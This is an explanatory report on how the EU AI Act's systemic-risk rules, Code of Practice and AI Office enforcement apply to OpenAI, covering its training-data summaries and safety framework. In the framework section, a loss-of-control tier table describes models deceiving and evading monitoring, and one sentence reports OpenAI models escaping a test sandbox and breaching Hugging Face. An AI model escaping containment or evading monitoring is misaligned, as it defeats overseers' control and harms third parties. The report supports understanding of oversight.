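# OpenAI and the EU AI Office: duties and compliance as a provider of systemic-risk models

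## The EU rules for the most capable AI models and how they apply to OpenAI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. A separate chapter deals with the models inside those products. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a model as a component that becomes a system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

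A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual unit of computing effort) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition can still exclude a narrow model above that compute threshold or include a versatile one below it.

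The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. It alone can enforce this part of the Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since August 2026, the Office has also enforced the transparency rules and the bans on certain AI practices for systems built by the same company as their underlying model, including ChatGPT.

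The EU rules apply to OpenAI even though it is based in the United States. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) names the company as an example of a provider and explains that non-European firms must comply if they want to serve EU customers.

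Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, whether through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), a download, a cloud service or a finished app. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can also count if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

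### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said "a handful" of companies were developing them.

A model can be classed as a systemic-risk model in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Commission interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total has such capabilities, unless the provider shows otherwise. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The Commission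 can change the threshold as technology advances, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

A common rule of thumb makes the number easier to picture. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Take a model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

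6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25

The result is almost twice the threshold, so the presumption applies. With half the training text, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. These figures are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.

A developer settles both quantities, or at least has a good idea of them, before a large training run starts. According to a recital in the Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week period can therefore start before the model is finished.

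When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider must prove this. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider cannot postpone them by filing a weak case.

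The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can also do so when it learns of a model that the provider should have reported but did not. A provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess a designation, and must give new reasons.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public, and the Commission does not appear to have confirmed a notification or designation for any particular OpenAI model. The lack of a designation would be little evidence that a model falls outside the systemic-risk rules, since a model that meets the capability condition needs no designation.

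The indirect evidence is much stronger, as both the Commission and OpenAI are acting as though the systemic-risk rules apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's 2026 document on its legal safety obligations, describes its processes for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation" and lists the EU's Code of Practice among the rules the framework is meant to satisfy. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI in November 2026 how it had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices after recent incidents. It is not public which OpenAI models the rules cover or from what date.

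### What the Act requires

Article 53 sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 52 sets the duty to notify.

| Duty | Article | Models covered | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: architecture, training process, data, computing resources, energy use | 53 | All | AI Office, on request |
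| Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems | 53 | All | Those companies |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | All | No duty in the Act to publish it |
| Summary of the content used for training | 53 | All | The public |
| Notification of the model | 52 | Systemic risk | Commission |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | 55 | Systemic risk | AI Office, through supervision |
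| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55 | Systemic risk | AI Office, through supervision |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | 55 | Systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 55 | Systemic risk | AI Office, through supervision |

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market.

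The last column matters to anyone judging OpenAI from outside because only the training-data summary must be made public. OpenAI acknowledges that obligation by article number in *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, which also has a form EU customers can use to request model documentation. Most of the other information passes between OpenAI and the AI Office.

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks a provider has to look for: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, harm to fundamental rights, and incidents involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological materials.

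Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from the heavier duties. A provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence can avoid the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not if the model carries systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then it has to document only its own changes. When an ordinary business adapts a GPT model, OpenAI remains responsible for the original.

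### The Code of Practice and OpenAI's signature

The Act states these duties in general terms. It does not specify, for instance, how often a provider must evaluate a model or what a risk assessment should contain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, turns the duties into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is written for models with systemic risk.

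OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made this conditional on the AI Board, which represents the member states, approving the text in its adequacy assessment. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool and published the first signatories, about 26 companies including OpenAI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI restated its support a year later in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which also endorses a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. That second code does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

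Signing the Code of Practice gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means and persuade the European Commission that those means are adequate. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that in practice, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that any fines were also expected to be smaller for signatories.

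The Act imposes the same duties on providers whether or not they sign, and a signatory can still be investigated or fined. The Commission lets providers sign the safety and security chapter even if they have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one, so OpenAI's signature is only supporting evidence of its models' status.

### Three dates

OpenAI's duties as a provider began on 2 August 2025. From that day, a company placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market had to comply with the rules and notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

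By August 2026, OpenAI had been under the systemic-risk obligations for a year, but people often confuse the first two dates. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report of 31 July 2026, that the Act would come into force that Sunday. The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions also gives August 2026 as the start of the systemic-risk obligations.

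During the year in between, providers had a legal duty to comply but faced no sanction if they didn't. The AI Office could approach them informally but could not compel them. It also promised that, for the first year only, it would work with signatories that had not implemented every commitment at once and treat them as acting in good faith.

OpenAI's deadline for compliance depends on when it released each model. GPT-4o was already available in July 2024, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to make it comply. This grace period does not cover models first released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to identify which of their models qualify for the grace period and to document their reasoning. The firm also notes that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement.

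### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice, and the Commission expects to intensify them now that enforcement has begun. If they fall short, the Commission can use its formal powers, which increase in severity.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

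Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model directly, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the practical details. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can include source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. The Commission can also have a provider switch off logging that would trace the evaluators' work. Before August the Office lacked these powers, and the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, before the company agreed in June.

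Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can also offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and then close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. For example, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement.

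**Fines (Article 101).** The ceiling is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The two amounts meet at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million:

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
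| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

OpenAI's revenue runs into the billions, so the 3% ceiling determines its maximum fine. The same ceiling applies when a company fails to comply with a request for information or an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. A company can therefore be fined for failing to cooperate even if its model is found to meet the rules.

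Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of the conduct ending if it was continuing. Any step in the investigation interrupts that period.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, national market surveillance authorities can ask the Office to enforce the rules, and companies that build on a model can lodge complaints with it. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

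### Who does the work

Press reports put the AI Office's staff at just over 140, with around 36 to 40 people in its AI safety unit. The reported numbers differ mostly because some cover the whole Office and others only part of it. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later a Commission official gave Soares a total of 145 across six teams, with 38 people in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which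 is apparently the same safety unit.

McNeil reported that the AI Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies, but Soares describes 38 extra posts that the Commission has proposed and that still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is safer not to count them yet. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, which is more than the whole Office employs now.

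## OpenAI's training-data summary and copyright policy

Article 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the content used to train its models and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rightsholder has opted out. As the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *AI's copyright tango*, rightsholders don't know whether developers respect those opt-outs, because no public record shows which works went into training. OpenAI's copyright policy has to cover opt-outs, and its training-data summary should give rightsholders, and others such as privacy advocates and researchers, enough information to exercise their rights.

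A dispute between Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, and Google over its Gemini chatbot illustrates the problem. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the mining exception covers the training of language models. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that the training questions were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

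### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a three-part form that covers all stages of training, from the first large run to later fine-tuning.

The first part identifies the provider and the model, gives the date the model reached the EU market, and describes the data in general terms, including its languages and the latest collection date. For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size bands:

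| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are so wide that the top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom. The think tank Open Future, in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, had proposed precise figures and complained that the Commission had weakened that proposal.

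The second part covers data sources, and the detail required varies by source. A provider must name and link every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public-dataset material it used for that type of data. For example, a provider that used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name any dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. For commercially licensed data, it only has to confirm that licences exist and tick the types of data, since the rightsholders already know about their own deals. It must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known.

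The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), describe how they behave, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Small companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The provider must also disclose which of its products supplied user data and which AI models generated synthetic training data.

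The third part, on data processing, covers how the provider respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it tried to keep illegal content out of the training data.

A provider can keep secret the exact mix of sources, the individual works, its licensing partners and any private datasets that aren't publicly known. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list, but this is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check individual works.

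The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training changes what the summary should contain, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after these duties began. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026), an unsigned article, Euractiv's Maximilian Henning reported in August 2025 that the model appeared to have neither a training-data summary nor a copyright policy. Uuk also covered the concerns about GPT-5's compliance in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that September.

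Whether OpenAI was late depends on whether GPT-5 was a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which it learns from most of its data. The lifecycle also includes anything the same provider does to the model afterwards. If GPT-5 came from a fresh pre-training run, OpenAI owed a summary on release day. If OpenAI made it by training an older model further, GPT-5 could count as a continuation of that model and share its deadline of August 2027.

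OpenAI's public description of GPT-5's training data gives little detail. It is a single sentence in the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, and it names public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the sentence in full. It treats GPT-5 as a new model bound by the rules and suggests that OpenAI, Google and Mistral were stalling until enforcement began.

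The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on GPT-5's status, and OpenAI's public AI Act pages don't settle the question. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists GPT-5 separately from the "GPT-4 family" among the models that generated synthetic data. This is slight evidence that OpenAI regards GPT-5 as a distinct model, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had its own pre-training run.

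### What OpenAI has published since

For most of the following year, OpenAI published no summaries that outsiders could find. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading companies' vague disclosures complied. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing using the template. OpenAI's help page on the AI Act had no summaries in early June.

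The first summaries appeared later that month, about five weeks before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, tracks them across the industry. By 2 December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found seven from OpenAI, covering GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, GPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare.

The dates in three of them show how OpenAI's timing changed:

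| Model | On the EU market | Date on the current summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 (an earlier version was dated 26 June) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

GPT-5.2 is a clearer case than GPT-5. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of an earlier model and that it entered the EU market in December 2025, so the August 2027 deadline doesn't apply. Almost six months later, the help page still had no summary for it. The summary was late by the Commission's timetable, although the AI Office could not fine anyone for it at the time. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra was on time.

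AIAL also lists four OpenAI models that it believes need a summary but found none for: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sora 2 and GPT-OSS. The exemption for open-source models would not excuse GPT-OSS, because the exemption doesn't cover the summary requirement. AIAL calls its analysis preliminary. It doesn't include GPT-5 in either its list of summaries found or its list of missing ones.

A missing summary isn't necessarily a breach. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) concedes that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol is built on Luna. OpenAI also says its summaries cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". But the Commission wants a shared summary to specify every model and version it covers, and OpenAI's wording doesn't identify the later releases.

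The summaries are also hard to find. AIAL complained that OpenAI links to them from a general help page rather than from its model documentation, whereas the Commission's notice calls for publication alongside the model.

### The GPT-5.5 summary, line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) follows the template's structure. The table compares its main entries with what the form requires.

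| Template field | OpenAI's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and market date | OpenAI Ireland Ltd; GPT-5.5; 23 April 2026 | Complete |
| Version, with links to earlier ones | "v1"; no link to the June version | Partial |
| Size of the data | Highest band for text, images, audio and video | Complete |
| Latest collection date | "Some data" collected no later than February 2026 | Partial |
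| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, for text; no link | Partial |
| Licensed data, yes or no | "Other", a box that is not on the form | No direct answer |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Partial |
| Crawler and collection period | GPTBot; about 2018 to December 2025 | Complete |
| Top 10% of domain names | Categories of website | Missing |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Complete |
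| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4 named; third-party models unnamed | Partial |
| Respect for opt-outs | GPTBot follows robots.txt | Complete for OpenAI's own crawling |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Partial |

By naming its Irish company as the provider, OpenAI also avoids the need for an authorised representative.

The most serious omission is the list of domain names. The form calls for the top 10% of domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample entry, but OpenAI names only categories, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't tell from these whether OpenAI scraped its site. OpenAI does have an argument, since the Commission's notice describes the list as a summary in "summarised narrative form", but the form's instruction is more specific. As of August 2026, AIAL had not found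 any provider that listed the websites it crawled.

The entry on public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI ticked all four types of data (text, images, audio and video) but named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It listed Common Crawl only under text and didn't specify which snapshots it used. Naming no datasets for the other three types could be correct only if no public dataset exceeded 3% of the total for its type. OpenAI would then have needed at least 34 public datasets for each of those types, since 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI left some out.

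The summaries' wording barely changes from model to model. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI moved video data from the middle band to the highest and updated the dates and the list of models that generated synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) moves the start of the crawling period from 2018 back to March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, and does not explain why.

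### The copyright policy

OpenAI's AI Act help page and its training-data summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra do not include a document identified as its Article 53 copyright policy. The summary template encourages providers to link to a summary of the policy if they have made one public, and OpenAI entered "N/A" in that field. The Act requires a provider to have a policy but not to publish it, so this is not evidence of a breach. The Commission's first formal requests to AI developers in August 2026 also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

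OpenAI discloses parts of its practice in the summaries. It designed its web crawler, GPTBot, to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what they may collect, and not to bypass paywalls or logins. For public datasets, OpenAI applies opt-outs "where those signals are available". It also uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites to decide which sites to exclude. OpenAI's help page has a form for complaints about the company's compliance with the Code's copyright chapter.

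OpenAI's July 2026 statement on the AI Act opens by listing its themes as safety, security, transparency and provenance. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, the statement covers neither the training-data summary nor the copyright policy. The article also wrongly claims that OpenAI's help page had no link to a summary. The page had a section for training-data summaries by 31 July, and AIAL had already found the GPT-5.5 summary through it.

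### How OpenAI's documentation scores

AIAL has graded 64 summaries from across the industry on two scales, defined in its *Methodology*. "Transparency" measures whether a summary is clear, accurate and consistent, and "usefulness" measures whether people can understand the training process and act on the information. These are the researchers' criteria, not a legal test. The scores below, out of 100, come from AIAL's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

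| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 97 | 97 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 90 | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 57 | 48 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 54 | 58 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 53 | 48 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 32 | 24 |

OpenAI's six graded summaries score between 64 and 69 for transparency and between 42 and 47 for usefulness. They are more transparent than those of several of its main rivals, but slightly less useful. In the GPT-5.5 summary, the section on crawled data scores 24 for usefulness and the section on public datasets scores 7.

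AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) grades the June version of that summary and gives the wrong release date for the model. Neither point changes the assessment much, because the July version still names only Common Crawl and lists no domains.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on their general openness before OpenAI had published any of its summaries. Among the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI and Meta fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

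Signing the Code of Practice may do little to improve a company's documentation. *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* quotes a 2026 benchmark in which signatories scored "only marginally higher overall" than other providers. Most of their advantage was in documents for business customers, not in disclosures about training data. The article does not give the benchmark's title, authors or sample, so the finding is weak evidence on its own. AIAL's scores allow a rough comparison. Meta, which refused to sign, scored 14 points lower than OpenAI on transparency but one point higher on usefulness.

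## OpenAI's safety framework and the AI Office's requests for information

OpenAI writes its training-data summaries for the public, but its safety documents under Article 55 go mostly to the AI Office. Outsiders have to judge the safety documents from a public summary, the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models, and what officials reveal about their questions to the company.

### What the Code's safety chapter asks for

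The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes a process that begins well before a model's release. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, turned the chapter into a sample framework for companies to adapt. In outline, the process runs as follows:

1. The provider writes a safety and security framework. It defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the criteria for accepting a risk. It also estimates when its models will reach higher tiers.
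2. Before releasing a model, the provider identifies the risks, tests the model for them and decides whether they are acceptable.
3. It adds safeguards against misuse and dangerous behaviour, and security measures against theft of the model.
4. Independent outside evaluators also test the model. A provider can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
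5. The provider sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model. It keeps monitoring the model and updates the report when the risks change.

Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework, so the AI Office should have a fuller version. OpenAI also publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards, but how much more the model reports contain is not public.

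### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI published the framework on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after its systemic-risk duties began and about nine weeks before the AI Office could enforce them. The company's existing Preparedness Framework, its own policy for managing severe risks, remains in force. OpenAI (2026) says the new document applies "relevant parts" of that older approach to specific legal obligations under the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

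One addition is a legal chain of responsibility. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its "GPAI-SR models in the EU" (general-purpose models with systemic risk) and makes the subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing those risks. OpenAI thus directly acknowledges that it has such models in the EU.

The framework covers four risks, all of which the Code requires every signatory to assess: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Critics cited in Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* say OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new framework has no category for threats to fundamental rights, which the European Commission also counts as a systemic risk.

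For three of the four risks, OpenAI defines tiers by what a model can do:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help similar to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
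| CBRN | Offers little beyond public information, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat unaided |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at expert level on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion |
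| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs evaluations with preset performance levels that suggest the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI also considers evidence such as adversarial testing by experts and outside evaluations. It then makes a "holistic judgment" about the tier and weighs the remaining risk against its safeguards. If the risk is still too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards. The company writes that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

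### What the framework leaves open

The framework doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and it doesn't tie any tier to particular safeguards. For example, the framework describes what a tier 2 cyber model can do, but not what OpenAI must do before releasing one. It also doesn't give the tiers of OpenAI's current models or estimate when future models will reach higher ones. The confidential version may cover some of this.

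Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this kind of discretion is a general weakness of the system. Providers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. In a related open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

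The framework is least developed on harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which may become visible only once people run them. But it means OpenAI has no published threshold for one of the four risks when it decides whether to release a model.

The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its security measures include running models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with outgoing connections restricted by default. Less than two months after publishing the framework, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

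OpenAI's public wording doesn't commit it to outside evaluation. The company "may" seek input from external experts, which "may" include independent evaluators. The Code makes outside evaluation the default but allows exceptions. OpenAI could still be meeting the Code in practice.

On model reports, the framework has more detail. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's abilities. Every six months it will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

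- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

OpenAI's release schedule may make the six-month check less important. GPT-5.5 reached the EU market 133 days after GPT-5.2, and GPT-6 Astra followed after another 133 days. At that pace, a flagship model has a successor, with its own assessment, within six months of its release.

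The framework never mentions sending model reports to the AI Office. This is probably a gap in the summary rather than a refusal, since OpenAI accepted that duty when it signed the Code. In the section on incidents, which is similarly general, OpenAI promises reports to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". It also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and drawing up a remediation plan if it finds it isn't following the Code. It will publish a log of material changes within 30 days but doesn't promise to publish the review.

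### Cooperation before August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before enforcement began as "very cooperative".

OpenAI's most visible contribution was an offer of model access in May 2026, while the EU was trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that could find software vulnerabilities and exploit gaps in cyber defences. Despite its headline, LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes an offer and continuing talks. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier credited OpenAI with "proactively offering" access, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO.

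At that stage, the Commission hadn't decided who would use the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* lists three candidates: the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the Commission's digital policy department.

By 10 September, ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to a timeline in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI had therefore given ENISA access to a powerful model, but it had released Astra only that month, and it isn't clear whether the EU ever received the model OpenAI offered in May. Osborne's letter presented that offer as help with cyber defence. ENISA's testing for that purpose is different from an AI Office evaluation of whether OpenAI complies with the Act.

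Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI's statement at the end of July set out how its practices fit the Code. The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

### The first formal requests

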